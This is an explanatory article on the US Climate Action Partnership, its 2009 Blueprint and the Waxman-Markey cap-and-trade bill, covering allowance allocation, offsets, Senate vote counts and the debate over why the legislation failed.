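# The US Climate Action Partnership and the failure of cap-and-trade in 2009–2010

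## What cap-and-trade is and what passing it required

The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) was a coalition of large companies and environmental organizations formed in January 2007 to write a plan for limiting the country's greenhouse gas emissions and persuade Congress to enact it. The coalition published its detailed plan, the Blueprint, in January 2009. A bill close to that plan, the American Clean Energy and Security Act, passed the House of Representatives in June 2009. It is usually called Waxman-Markey, after its sponsors Henry Waxman and Edward Markey. The Senate never voted on a counterpart, and its leaders gave up the attempt in July 2010. Participants and scholars still disagree about why the effort failed.

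### How a cap works

The Blueprint and the House bill both relied on cap-and-trade. The government sets how many tonnes of greenhouse gas a group of polluters may emit in a year and issues that many allowances, each a permit to emit one tonne. Every company must hand in one allowance for each tonne it has emitted and may sell any it has left over. The government issues fewer allowances over time, so total emissions fall on a schedule no matter which companies make the cuts.

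The cap reduces emissions, and trading only lowers the cost of the reduction. Suppose two firms each emit 100 tonnes a year and the government wants to cut the total from 200 to 140. Firm A runs old, wasteful equipment and can cut up to 60 tonnes at $20 a tonne. Firm B has already made its easy improvements, so further cuts would cost it $60 a tonne. If a regulator orders each firm to cut 30 tonnes, A spends $600 and B spends $1,800, for a total of $2,400.

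Now suppose the government gives each firm 70 allowances and lets them trade. A cuts 60 tonnes for $1,200, which leaves it emitting 40 tonnes with 30 allowances to spare. B buys those 30 at, say, $40 each and cuts nothing. B pays $1,200 instead of $1,800, and A recovers the full cost of its cuts. Emissions are still 140 tonnes, but the cuts cost $1,200 instead of $2,400. The saving comes entirely from the difference between the two firms' costs of cutting a tonne, so trading would save nothing if those costs were equal.

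The government could also auction the 140 allowances instead of giving them away. At $40 each, the firms would pay $5,600, and A would still make all the cuts because cutting at $20 is still cheaper than buying at $40. In theory, then, the choice between an auction and free allocation (handing out allowances without charge) affects who gets the money but not total emissions. But the allowances in this example are worth more than four times what the cuts cost, so legislators have a great deal to hand out and every company has a reason to lobby for a share.

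A tax on emissions would also push A to cut before B, but it fixes the price of a tonne and leaves the quantity to the market. It also had a bad political history in the United States. In 1993 the House narrowly passed an energy tax, and observers blamed the vote for helping to unseat 27 House Democrats the next year. *The Too Polite Revolution* (Bartosiewicz and Miley 2013) reports that environmental groups and politicians concluded from this that backing a pure energy tax was too risky. A large part of cap-and-trade's appeal was that it did not look like a tax.

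### The acid rain precedent

Environmental groups also believed they had seen cap-and-trade work. In the 1980s, sulfur dioxide from coal-fired power plants was causing acid rain on northeastern lakes and forests. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 aimed to cut annual sulfur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. The first phase, from 1995, applied to the 263 dirtiest generating units. From 2000, a national cap of 8.95 million tons covered about 3,200 units, nearly every fossil-fueled plant in the continental United States. Congress gave the plants most of the allowances for free, let owners bank unused ones for later years, and set a fine of $2,000 for each ton over the limit.

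*The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins 2012) describes the results as exceptionally good. SO2 emissions from power plants fell 36 percent between 1990 and 2004 while coal-fired generation grew by a quarter, and compliance was almost total. The paper estimates that the program cost between 15 and 90 percent less than conventional regulation would have, depending on which form of regulation is used for comparison.

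The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) had helped draft this law, and EDF's president, Fred Krupp, had argued for the approach behind it years earlier. *Naming the Problem*, by the political scientist Skocpol (2013), traces his argument to an article he published in the *Wall Street Journal* in November 1986. Krupp wrote that the first environmentalists had conserved land and the next generation had sued and regulated polluters. He proposed a third stage, in which environmentalists would work with business and look for measures that also served growth and jobs. Many environmentalists distrusted this idea, but Krupp went ahead, working on acid rain with George H. W. Bush's White House and with Jim Rogers, a utility executive who later ran Duke Energy and joined USCAP.

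The sulfur precedent applied to carbon less well than its admirers hoped. Railroad deregulation had made it cheap to ship low-sulfur coal from Wyoming and Montana to plants in the Midwest, and Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to that rather than to the trading program. Just over half of the units in the first phase complied mainly by switching to cleaner coal or blending it in, but there is no low-carbon coal to switch to. The sulfur program also dealt almost entirely with one industry, in which regulators set electricity prices according to costs, so lawmakers could assume that the value of free allowances would reach customers. An economy-wide carbon cap would cover many industries that set their own prices.

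The price of sulfur allowances had also dropped sharply by the time USCAP was drafting its plan. The Bush administration had tried to tighten the sulfur limits through a new rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2008, and allowances fell from $315 to $115 in a day.

The political side of the precedent was even more fragile. The 1990 amendments passed the Senate 89–11 and the House 401–21, with 87 percent of Republicans in each chamber in favor. Advocates of a carbon cap expected some of that bipartisan support to survive, and they expected corporate allies to deliver it. Skocpol's sharpest criticism is that they "simply assumed" that business support would bring Republican votes. She contrasts them with the advocates of health care reform, who prepared for 2009 by studying why their effort had failed in 1993–94, while the climate groups prepared to repeat a success. She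 adds, fairly, that this did not look irrational at the time.

### Why the Senate needed sixty votes

A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but opponents can keep it from reaching a vote by prolonging debate indefinitely, or threatening to, which is called a filibuster. The Senate can end debate through a vote called cloture, which requires three-fifths of all sitting senators, whether or not they are present, or 60 votes when no seats are vacant. An absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against cloture.

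One important exception is reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets certain tax and spending bills pass the Senate by simple majority. Democrats used it in March 2010 to complete the health care law. The climate legislation of 2009–10 did not go through reconciliation, so its supporters needed 60 votes.

In October 2003 John McCain, a Republican, and Joe Lieberman, a Democrat, forced a Senate vote on a cap-and-trade proposal and lost 43–55. AIP's *Senate Roll Call Vote on Greenhouse Gases Control Amendment* (2003) records 36 Democrats and six Republicans in favor, with ten Democrats against. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Casts Historic Vote on McCain-Lieberman Global Warming Bill* (2003), Lieberman called the result "an important moral victory" and McCain predicted that they would win over time. A revised version lost 38–60 in June 2005.

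The next attempt, in June 2008, was a bill by Lieberman and the Republican John Warner. The Senate first agreed by 74–14 to take the bill up, as ProPublica's *Senate Vote 141* shows. Republican leaders then made the clerks read all 492 pages aloud, which took about nine hours. The majority leader, Harry Reid, called for cloture, and the motion failed on 6 June. The Congressional Record (2008) gives the count as 48 to 36, with 16 senators absent.

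Those numbers encouraged supporters. Six absent senators, including McCain and Barack Obama, had said they would have voted yes, bringing total support to 54. The Washington Times (2008) quoted Senator John Kerry as convinced that supporters would get close to 60 votes once some differences were worked out. Krupp said in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Majority of Senate Voices Support for Progress on Comprehensive Climate Change Bill* (2008) that both the vote and the bill were stronger than those of three years before.

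But some senators voted for cloture, which ends debate, without supporting the bill. The same day, ten Democrats wrote to Barbara Boxer, the bill's manager, that they could not support its final passage. Nine of them had just voted for cloture, according to Hill Heat's *Ten Democratic Senators Voice Industry-Based Concerns With Climate Legislation* (2008). Subtracting those nine from Kerry's 54 leaves 45, five short of a tie.

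Grist's *Letter it all out* reported that the ten came from energy-producing and manufacturing states and said in their letter that they supported cap-and-trade in principle. They wanted tighter limits on cost, more free allowances for regulated utilities, more help for manufacturers, and a single federal program in place of state ones. Hill Heat, a hostile commentator, objected that the bill already gave 18 percent of its initial allowances to fossil-fueled generators and 11 percent to energy-intensive manufacturers, and that the demands matched those of the industry lobbies fighting it. The letter could have been an opening bid or a polite refusal, and the text alone does not show which. Anyone planning a bill for 2009 had to guess, and a plan built on concessions to industry made sense only if at least some of the ten meant what they wrote.

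### The position in January 2009

The prospects for passing cap-and-trade looked better than they ever had. Obama and his Republican opponent, McCain, had both promised a cap during the campaign, and Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress. Obama's first budget listed climate legislation among his main reforms and relied on revenue from auctioning every allowance, which conflicted with the free allocation USCAP had just proposed in its Blueprint.

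The economy made cap-and-trade hard to pass. The country was in a deep recession after the 2008 financial crisis, most Americans wanted Washington to deal with jobs first, and a cap works by making fossil energy more expensive.

The Senate vote count was less obvious and probably less favorable. The Democratic caucus, including two independents, reached exactly 60 members only later in 2009. Four Democrats had voted against cloture in 2008: Sherrod Brown of Ohio, Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, Tim Johnson of South Dakota and Mary Landrieu of Louisiana. If those four did so again, four Republicans had to vote yes, plus one more for every further Democrat lost. Skocpol writes that everyone involved knew from the start that a bloc of Democrats from coal and oil states would vote no. In August 2009, ten Democratic senators, all from coal-dependent states with large manufacturing sectors, wrote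 to Obama asking for trade protections in any climate bill. Grist (2009) described each of them as a potential swing vote, and five had said the year before that they would have opposed the Lieberman-Warner bill.

Fewer Republicans remained who might make up the difference. Seven had voted for cloture in 2008, but Warner then retired, and Elizabeth Dole, Gordon Smith and John Sununu lost their seats that November. Democrats replaced all four, which enlarged the party's majority but added little support for a climate bill, since those seats had already supplied yes votes. Supporters therefore relied heavily on McCain, who had sponsored cap-and-trade bills for years. "We invested a lot in John McCain," one participant later told Skocpol.

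### Chronology

The House vote took place on 26 June 2009, according to *ROLL 400*, the Clerk of the House's official list of votes. Skocpol mistakenly dates it to 29 June.

- **January 2007:** USCAP announces itself publicly, with ten companies among its founders.
- **2 April 2007:** The Supreme Court rules in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that the Environmental Protection Agency has authority to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act.
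- **6 June 2008:** The Lieberman-Warner bill fails in the Senate, 48–36 on cloture.
- **15 January 2009:** USCAP publishes its Blueprint, five days before Obama takes office.
- **26 June 2009:** The House passes Waxman-Markey, 219–212. ProPublica's *House Vote 477* counts eight Republicans in favor and 44 Democrats against.
- **August 2009:** Protesters from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, confront Democratic members of Congress at public meetings over health care and the climate bill.
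- **January 2010:** Scott Brown, a Republican, wins a special election for a Massachusetts Senate seat, and the Democrats lose their sixtieth vote.
- **March 2010:** Congress completes the health care law.
- **April 2010:** Talks among Senators Kerry, Lieberman and the Republican Lindsey Graham over a Senate climate bill break down.
- **July 2010:** Reid abandons the effort without a floor vote.
- **November 2010:** Republicans win control of the House.

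## How USCAP wrote its legislative plan

USCAP grew out of conversations that began in 2004 among Fred Krupp of EDF, Jonathan Lash of the World Resources Institute (an environmental research group) and Jeffrey Immelt, chief executive of General Electric. GE was the country's largest maker of wind turbines and stood to earn billions from a shift to cleaner energy. Immelt also thought tougher emissions rules were coming anyway, and by 2006 he was ready to join a coalition that would ask Congress for them. According to Bartosiewicz and Miley, Krupp, Lash and GE executives drew up the goals and the invitation list over dinner with leaders of the Pew Center on Global Climate Change, a policy group that already ran a council of corporations.

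The coalition went public on 22 January 2007. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Major Businesses and Environmental Leaders Unite to Call for Swift Action* (2007) lists ten founding companies: four utilities (Duke Energy, PG&E, FPL Group and PNM Resources), four manufacturers (General Electric, DuPont, Caterpillar and Alcoa), the oil company BP America and the bank Lehman Brothers. The environmental founders were EDF, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the Pew Center and the World Resources Institute.

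Some of these companies expected to profit from a cap. DuPont, for example, made fourteen of the products that went into each GE turbine. Duke, with twenty coal-burning plants, mainly wanted a say in how the limits would work. DuPont's Michael Parr told Bartosiewicz and Miley, "You're either at the table or on the menu." Companies also preferred a single federal program to fifty state programs or to rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

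USCAP members paid dues of $100,000 a year, according to Skocpol, and each had to commit its chief executive to the talks. From July 2006 the members' staffs met at the Meridian Institute, a mediation firm in Washington, and worked through the plan point by point. They adopted nothing without consensus, so every member had a veto.

### From principles to a plan

USCAP's first document, *A Call for Action* (2007), was loose enough for every member to sign. Members asked Congress to hold emissions to 100–105 percent of then-current levels within five years of enactment, 90–100 percent within ten and 70–90 percent within fifteen, and to aim for a cut of 60 to 80 percent by 2050. At the weak end of those ranges, emissions could have been no lower ten years after enactment. Members also agreed that companies should get "a significant portion" of the allowances free at first.

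The members only listed options for limiting costs. One was a safety valve, under which the government sells extra allowances at a fixed price whenever the market price reaches that level. This limits what companies pay but lets emissions exceed the cap. Coal was already a difficult subject. In a footnote to a later edition, members explained that they had reworded the coal section to clarify their intent, and they declined to take a common position on any particular project.

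Members then spent two years disagreeing about specific bills. In July 2007 Senators Jeff Bingaman and Arlen Specter proposed a cap with a safety valve. Duke's chief executive, Jim Rogers, called the bill sensible, but USCAP's environmental members opposed it. Only six of the companies and three of the groups backed the Lieberman-Warner bill in 2008. Later that year USCAP persuaded two former opponents of climate legislation, Representatives John Dingell and Rick Boucher, to write a bill. The environmental groups said its 6 percent cut in emissions by 2020 was too small.

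USCAP published the Blueprint on 15 January 2009. The *Summary Overview* from C2ES, the Pew Center's successor, describes it as a response to federal policymakers who had asked for a detailed consensus. USCAP's representatives presented it to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the same day (Petroleum Economist, 2009).

By then the coalition had 26 companies, including the three Detroit carmakers and the oil companies BP, Shell and ConocoPhillips. Its five environmental groups were four founding members and the Nature Conservancy. The National Wildlife Federation had joined after the launch but left just before publication. Its senior vice president, Jeremy Symons, told Bartosiewicz and Miley that the plan "needed to be stronger" and that it was the wrong time to commit to a compromise.

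### What the Blueprint contained

USCAP's *A Blueprint for Legislative Action* (2009) proposed bringing emissions to 97–102 percent of their 2005 level by 2012, 80–86 percent by 2020, 58 percent by 2030 and 20 percent by 2050. The 2012 and 2020 targets are ranges because members never agreed on a single number. A footnote lets each member lobby for its preferred target within the range.

The companies accepted much stricter targets than they had in 2007. The Call for Action would have allowed 90–100 percent of current emissions ten years after a law passed, which meant 2019 for a law passed in 2009. USCAP now settled on emissions 14 to 20 percent below the 2005 level by 2020, and its goal for 2050 was at the strict end of the earlier range. The environmental groups compromised too. They had wanted emissions 25 to 40 percent below the 1990 level by 2020, and the 1990 level was a good deal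 lower than the 2005 one.

USCAP paired tighter targets with a large supply of offsets, which are credits for emission cuts made outside the cap that companies can use in place of allowances. USCAP said it recommended "generous limits on the use of offsets" because the target was stringent. The plan would have let companies use up to 2 billion tonnes a year at first. A new Carbon Market Board could have raised the limit to 3 billion, half from the United States and half from abroad.

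The country emitted roughly 7 billion tonnes in 2005, so a 20 percent cut comes to about 1.4 billion. In theory, companies could have met the whole 2020 target by buying offsets and kept emitting as before. This would have done the climate no harm if each offset represented a real cut that would not otherwise have happened. USCAP wanted the EPA to set standards to ensure this, but critics had little faith in them. ThinkProgress' *NRDC and EDF endorse the weak, coal-friendly, rip-offset-heavy USCAP climate plan* is an example of their reaction.

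Members proposed replacing the safety valve with a reserve of offsets, some from slowing tropical deforestation, which the board would sell whenever allowance prices crossed a threshold. If the reserve ran short, the board could add allowances borrowed from future years. Borrowing lets companies emit sooner without raising total emissions, so the environmental groups had largely won the argument they had been having with Rogers since 2007. They also got a minimum auction price of about $10 a tonne, meant to keep clean investments worthwhile.

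Under the plan, coal plants that received their first permits after 1 January 2009 would get no free allowances. Those permitted after 1 January 2015 could emit no more than 1,100 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, roughly half the rate of a conventional coal plant, and from 2020 the limit for new plants would fall to 800 pounds. Operators could meet these limits only by capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground. Plants permitted between those two dates in 2009 and 2015 would have to add capture equipment, but not until four years after a specified amount of capture capacity was running commercially.

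The coal-plant standard let the environmental groups say they had set an end date for conventional coal plants, but it would take effect on schedule only if the government met two conditions. Congress had to pay operators for each tonne of carbon dioxide they stored, and USCAP estimated the extra cost at $90 a tonne for the first projects. Federal agencies also had to finish the rules for transport and storage by 2012. If the government missed either condition, the standard would be delayed until three years after it had met both. Members stated that their unanimous support for the standard depended on the payments.

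Free allocation was the hardest issue to settle, and USCAP left it largely unresolved. The electric utilities wanted the largest share of free allowances, in proportion to their past emissions, and the oil refiners also wanted a sizable share. Members estimated that the allowances would be worth trillions of dollars over the life of the program, but the only share they suggested was 40 percent for the local companies that distribute electricity and gas. They reasoned that regulators could make these companies pass the value on to their customers.

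USCAP wrote criteria for allocating allowances to everyone else. Manufacturers facing foreign competitors without carbon limits would get enough free allowances to cover the policy's extra costs. Power generators that sold at market prices would get only enough to cover the costs they could not pass on. Free allocation to companies would shrink over time, but USCAP set no date for it to end. It left Congress to decide how to divide the rest of the allowances.

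### The bet on Republican votes

USCAP existed to change votes in Congress, which the environmental groups did not think they could do alone. NRDC's president, Frances Beinecke, told Bartosiewicz and Miley that the groups knew "the environmental community could not lift this across the finish line." They expected large companies to have influence with Republicans and members of both parties from states that mined or burned coal. In NRDC's *Business and Environmental Leaders Release Landmark Blueprint for Climate Protection Legislation* (2009), Lash argued that if such a diverse group could find common ground, "Congress can agree on effective legislation."

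This strategy assumed that USCAP's companies would use their influence to promote the plan, and that Republican senators would follow them even when their own voters disagreed. It also treated USCAP's companies as representative of business, although they were the ones that had chosen to negotiate. Southern Company and American Electric Power, the country's two largest emitters of carbon dioxide, did not want to join. A senator from Georgia or Ohio, where those companies had their headquarters, could listen to the local utility instead of DuPont. USCAP also did not invite the leading wind and solar companies, which had the most straightforward interest in a high carbon price. The Pew Center's Manik Roy said the choice of members was deliberate and that most of the companies "had something at risk under climate policy." That risk made their support more surprising, and perhaps more persuasive,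 but also gave them reasons to keep the policy mild.

### Foundation money

Wealthy donors backed the groups' strategy. In August 2007 consultants published "Design to Win," a report funded by six foundations on how philanthropists could best fight global warming. "Design to Win" estimated that donors were spending $210 million a year on the problem and needed to spend $525 million to $660 million, including $80 million to $100 million on carbon policy. The Hewlett, Packard and McKnight foundations responded in 2008 by committing more than $1.1 billion over five years to ClimateWorks, a new foundation headed by Hal Harvey, who had run Hewlett's environmental program.

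ClimateWorks also funded work in China, India, Europe and Latin America, so only part of the billion dollars was for cap-and-trade. About a third of its $92.7 million in grants in 2009 went to its American partner, the Energy Foundation, which spent $15.6 million that year on local, state and federal efforts to cap carbon or put a price on it. The Sea Change Foundation, which a hedge fund manager had set up, funded the groups directly, giving NRDC $2.9 million and EDF $1.5 million in 2009 for public education on climate and energy.

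Bartosiewicz and Miley argue that coordinated funding drew the groups toward "a preordained mission" when they might have found strategies of their own. USCAP was already seven months old when "Design to Win" appeared, which complicates this argument a little. But the funders had settled on cap-and-trade earlier. In 2002 Hewlett, with Harvey in charge of the effort, founded a bipartisan energy commission, which recommended an economy-wide cap-and-trade system in 2004. Several commissioners came from companies and groups that later joined USCAP. The foundations had spent years promoting the policy USCAP adopted, though they did not create the coalition, and they later made it much easier for the groups to keep pursuing that policy than to try something else.

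### Was the bargain lopsided?

Skocpol thinks the environmental groups were bound to lose ground in a coalition like USCAP. A member company could bargain for the most favorable bill possible while also belonging to a trade association that lobbied against any bill. Many did belong to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce or the main manufacturing and oil lobbies, all of which opposed climate legislation. In the Call for Action, members had pledged to work with Congress to enact a program, but the pledge did not mention trade associations.

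The environmental groups had no such second option. If Krupp had disowned a concession, the coalition might have fallen apart, and his whole career rested on deals with business. Skocpol argues that, in general, the side with fewer alternatives and a greater need for a deal will give more, "and do so again and again." She contrasts USCAP with Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups that organized in the states for health reform. Its leading members also contributed money and staff, but all committed to the same principles.

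Much of Skocpol's evidence comes from Pooley's *The Climate War* (2010), the fullest inside account. Eric Pooley, a journalist, spent about three years among people on every side of the fight and finished the book before the Senate effort collapsed, so the people he interviewed were not yet explaining a defeat. Pooley was not neutral, and he later became a senior vice president at EDF. *Contesting climate*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, calls Krupp his main environmentalist hero and finds that he consistently praises Rogers. This sympathy makes him a useful source for Skocpol's side of the argument. In an online interview, Pooley and De Leon-Horton's *Eric Pooley, "The Climate War"* (2010), he described Rogers as "playing every side." He also said that a carbon price generates so much money that each interest in the negotiations demands a share.

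The environmental groups gave ground before January 2009, but they also won tighter targets than in 2007, a conditional coal standard and a plan without a safety valve. Most importantly, they got 26 companies to endorse a mandatory limit on emissions. "The cap is the key," Krupp said in *Breakthrough Climate Change Agreement Opens Door for Federal Action in 2009* (2009), because it would draw private money into clean energy. The groups had also opposed the Bingaman-Specter and Dingell-Boucher bills while they were members of USCAP, without breaking up the coalition.

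Skocpol's argument is stronger for the period after the environmental groups signed the plan. From then on, a group that attacked free allowances or offsets would be attacking its own plan. The companies had signed it too, but their trade associations could attack it for them.

The environmental groups could have left USCAP, as the National Wildlife Federation did. USCAP published its plan without the federation, but it could hardly have done so if EDF and NRDC had also left. Kierán Suckling of the Center for Biological Diversity, which stayed outside USCAP, told Bartosiewicz and Miley that the groups "sat down with industry when they weren't threatened." That was a fair description of 2006, but it was less true after April 2007, when the Supreme Court opened the way to EPA regulation. PG&E's chief executive, Peter Darbee, warned that waiting until after 2008 might bring "solutions less sensitive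 to the needs of business."

By January 2009 the groups also had a president-elect who had promised to auction every allowance. They had accepted free allocation two years earlier, when their position was weaker, and did not reopen the question. This is probably the best evidence for Skocpol's view. But they also had to consider the Senate, where the ten Democrats who had written to Boxer wanted more free allowances. A bill that lost those senators would have needed even more Republicans.

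## Free allowances and offsets in the Waxman-Markey bill

Henry Waxman and Edward Markey introduced their bill on 15 May 2009, four months after USCAP published the Blueprint, and its emission targets closely followed USCAP's. The bill would have required companies to cut their emissions to 3 percent below the 2005 level in 2012, 17 percent below in 2020, 42 percent below in 2030 and 83 percent below in 2050 (EPA 2009). The 2020 target was the midpoint of USCAP's range of 14 to 20 percent, the 2030 target was the same as USCAP's, and the 2050 target was 3 percentage points stricter.

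The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, expected the cap to cover about 7,400 facilities. According to CBO's *H.R. 2454 American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009* (2009), power plants and the producers and importers of petroleum fuels would have needed allowances from 2012, large factories from 2014 and natural gas distributors from 2016. Refiners would have held allowances for the carbon dioxide from their customers' cars, so the government would not have had to regulate drivers. The number of allowances would have grown from 4.6 billion in 2012 to 5.5 billion in 2016 as more industries came in, then fallen to 5.1 billion in 2020 and 1 billion in 2050.

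The bill would have let companies bank unused allowances indefinitely. They could also have used the following year's allowances early without interest, or borrowed from up to five years ahead at 8 percent interest a year, payable in allowances. To cover 100 tonnes with allowances from four years ahead, a company would have had to hand over 32 extra. The House-passed text, *HR 2454* (2009), limited borrowing at interest to 15 percent of a company's emissions. A company that came up short would have owed twice the latest auction price for each missing tonne and would still have had to make up the tonnes the next year.

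### Who would get the allowances

Obama's promise to auction every allowance dated from his campaign. "No business will be allowed to emit any greenhouse gases for free," he said in October 2007, as Bartosiewicz and Miley report. Waxman and Markey went most of the way in the other direction. Their aides told reporters that the government would give away 85 percent of the allowances in the first year and auction 15 percent. Obama accepted that he had to compromise to get an agreement, according to Scientific American's *How Should the U.S. Apportion the Right to Pollute?*

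The table follows the plan in *Proposed Allowance Allocation* (Waxman and Markey, 2009), released on 14 May. The House changed some details before voting.

| Recipient | Share of allowances | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Local electricity distributors | 30% | Phases out from 2026 to 2030 |
| Coal plants selling at market prices, and plants tied to long-term contracts | 5% | Phases out from 2026 to 2030 |
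| Natural gas distributors | 9% | Phases out from 2026 to 2030 |
| States, for users of heating oil and propane | 1.5% | Phases out from 2026 to 2030 |
| Low- and moderate-income households, through an auction | 15% | Permanent |
| Manufacturers with high energy use and foreign competitors | 15% from 2014 | Shrinks with the cap; phases out after 2025 unless the president extends it |
| Oil refiners | 2% from 2014 | Ends in 2026 |
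| Carbon capture and storage | 2% from 2014 | 5% from 2018 |
| States, for renewable energy and efficiency | 10% | Falls in steps to 5% from 2022 |
| Electric and other advanced vehicles | 3% | 1% from 2018 to 2025 |
| Clean energy research centers | 1% | No change |
| Protection of tropical forests | 5% | 3% from 2026, 2% from 2031 |
| Adaptation to climate change in the United States | 2% | 4% from 2022, 8% from 2027 |
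| Adaptation and clean technology abroad | 2% | 4% from 2022, 8% from 2027 |
| Worker assistance and training | 0.5% | 1% from 2022 |

The 85–15 split was a simplification. CBO calculated that the government would auction 29.6 percent of allowances in 2012 and 2013, before manufacturers began to collect their share, and 17.5 to 17.9 percent from 2014 to 2019. From 2031 it would auction about 70 percent. Most of the money from these later auctions would have gone back to households, according to *Greenhouse Gas Legislation* (Holt and Whitney 2009), a summary for Congress of the version that the Energy and Commerce Committee approved.

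Electricity and gas distributors together got 39 percent of the allowances, just under the 40 percent that USCAP had suggested for them. Before the Blueprint, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft Allocation Options* (2008) had already offered electricity distributors 44.25 percent for the first two years.

Waxman and Markey wrote that the electricity companies would divide their allowances by "a formula recommended by the utility industry." Distributors would get half of their allowances in proportion to the past emissions of the plants that supplied them, and half in proportion to how much power they delivered. The emissions half favored companies that depended on coal, while the deliveries half favored those with nuclear or hydroelectric power. If two distributors delivered the same amount of power, but one relied on coal and accounted for 80 percent of their joint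 emissions, that one would get 65 percent of their joint allowances.

### Why a free allowance still costs something to use

Suppose a power plant emits 10 million tonnes a year and receives 6 million free allowances. It buys the other 4 million at $15 each, for $60 million. Under the full auction that Obama had promised, it would have bought all 10 million for $150 million. The free allowances are worth $90 million a year to the owner.

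Free allowances do not change what a plant's owner gains from cutting pollution. If allowances cost $15 each and the plant has fewer free ones than it needs, emitting one tonne less saves $15 because the plant buys one fewer allowance. It would save the same amount if it had to buy every allowance. If it had 12 million free allowances, more than it needed, it would earn $15 by selling one more. In each case, the owner profits only from cuts that cost less than $15 a tonne.

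Robert Stavins, the Harvard economist who co-wrote the study of sulfur trading, argued in Grist's *The wonderful politics of cap and trade* that a company treats even a free allowance as a cost, because using it means giving up the chance to sell it. David Montgomery had shown in 1972 that the initial allocation of allowances changes neither total emissions nor the cost of reducing them. Stavins thought this made cap-and-trade unusually well suited to Congress, because lobbying over allowances mostly redistributes money, while lobbying over a carbon tax usually ends in exemptions that weaken the policy.

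The result holds only if the plant's 6 million allowances do not depend on what it does now. If the government gave the plant 0.6 of an allowance for every tonne it emitted that year, cutting a tonne would save it one allowance but lose it 0.6, so the reward for the cut would fall from $15 to $6.

### Where the bill weakened the incentive

Waxman-Markey would have given manufacturers with foreign competitors free allowances in proportion to their current output. For example, a steel mill that emitted two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel might receive two free allowances for each tonne of steel it made. If allowances cost $15 each, another tonne of steel would require $30 worth of allowances and bring in $30 worth of free ones. The mill would still have a reason to make steel more cleanly, because it would gain $3 per tonne of steel by cutting its emissions to 1.8 tonnes. But it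 would have no reason to raise its price, so its customers would have no reason to use less steel.

The sponsors agreed to give steelmakers free allowances based on output because higher steel prices might have moved production to countries without a cap. Coal plants selling at market prices also got allowances based on output, although they had little foreign competition. Stavins called the coal plants' allowances a costly distortion because they discouraged the plants from burning less coal.

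The distributors' allowances raised a different problem, which was how distributors would pass the value on to their customers. State regulators could make them do so, as USCAP had argued. Power generators that sell at market prices, by contrast, would charge customers for the value of an allowance even if they had received it free, and their shareholders would keep the gain.

If a household uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year at 10 cents each and the carbon price adds 1 cent, the distributor can use its allowances to keep the rate at 10 cents, or it can charge 11 cents and send the household a fixed rebate of $100. The household pays $1,000 for the year either way. But using 1,000 fewer kilowatt-hours saves it $100 at the lower rate and $110 at the higher one, so customers conserve less electricity when distributors hold rates down. The cap still limits total emissions, so somebody else has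 to make a more expensive cut.

The bill's drafters knew about this and favored fixed rebates. Stavins describes the rebates as a requirement, while EPA (2009) writes only that the bill encouraged them. In its modeling, the agency assumed that distributors would give larger rebates to customers who used more power, which works like a lower rate. On that assumption, electricity prices in 2020 were the same with or without the bill. When the modelers removed the distributors' allowances, the manufacturers' rebates and the bill's efficiency programs, electricity prices rose 13 percent. Those runs do not show how much of the difference came from the distributors' allowances alone.

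Legislators from coal states could tell voters that their electricity rates would barely move for a decade, because the bill weakened the price signal that was supposed to make cap-and-trade cheap. By 2030, with the free allowances running out, electricity prices would have been 13 percent higher even under the bill as written.

### Was it a giveaway?

Critics on the left and right attacked the free allowances. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wanted more public spending on energy technology, claimed in *Climate Bill Analysis, Part 1* that the bill gave polluters nearly five times as much as it gave clean energy. Joe Barton, the senior Republican on the committee, accused Democrats of using allowances to buy votes.

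Stavins replied that classifying allowances by whether they were free was a mistake, because many free allowances went to recipients that would not keep the money. He calculated who would ultimately benefit from all the allowances between 2012 and 2050. Private industry's share was 17.1 percent: 8 percent for manufacturers with foreign competitors, 4.1 percent for carbon capture, 3 percent for coal plants selling at market prices, and 1 percent each for refiners and clean vehicles. The other 82.9 percent went to consumers and public purposes. He also cited two earlier studies of the share of allowances needed to offset losses to energy companies' shareholders. The estimates were 13 percent for fossil fuel producers in one study and 21 percent for energy producers and electricity generators in the other. By that standard, the bill compensated industry as a whole without enriching it, although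 particular companies could have done much better or worse.

CBO projected in *The Estimated Costs to Households From the Cap-and-Trade Provisions of H.R. 2454* (2009) that businesses would get about 50 percent of the allowance value in 2020, households about 30 percent, governments about 10 percent and recipients overseas 7 percent.

Most of the gap comes from how the two estimates treat distributors. Stavins counted all of their allowances as a benefit to consumers. Because distributors also serve offices and factories, CBO assigned $27 billion of their allowances to business customers and $14 billion to homes. Without that $27 billion, the business share in 2020 would have been about $20 billion, or roughly a fifth of the total, close to Stavins's 17 percent.

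Nearly a quarter of the allowances in Stavins's total had no assigned recipient, and almost all of their value was to reach households as rebates, mostly in later decades. Stavins gave a 2045 allowance the same weight as a 2015 one, which was reasonable because forecasters expected allowance prices to rise about as fast as the return on other investments. But a manufacturer could count on its 2015 allowances much more confidently than a household could count on a rebate from a future Congress.

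Peter Dorman, a supporter of cap-and-trade, objected in a reply in Grist to treating utilities' allowances as a gift to their customers. He asked what would make people use less electricity if the allowances kept it cheap. Fixed rebates are a good answer in theory, but state regulators would have had to insist on them, and many regulators were used to judging success by low rates.

The charge of a massive corporate giveaway was therefore exaggerated. But Stavins's figure of more than 80 percent was a best case that depended on regulators in fifty states and several decades of Congresses keeping to the plan.

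### Offsets

The allocation of allowances mostly determined who got the money, but offsets could change how much carbon dioxide went into the air. *HR 2454* let companies use up to 2 billion tonnes of offsets a year, the same starting limit as in the Blueprint. Half could come from the United States and half from abroad, but if domestic projects fell short, foreign credits could supply up to 1.5 billion tonnes.

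Each company could use offsets to meet up to a set share of its obligation. The government would calculate that share by dividing 2 billion by the sum of 2 billion and the previous year's allowances. The share would have risen from about 28 percent in 2020 to nearly two-thirds by 2050, because the limit on offsets stayed at 2 billion while the cap fell.

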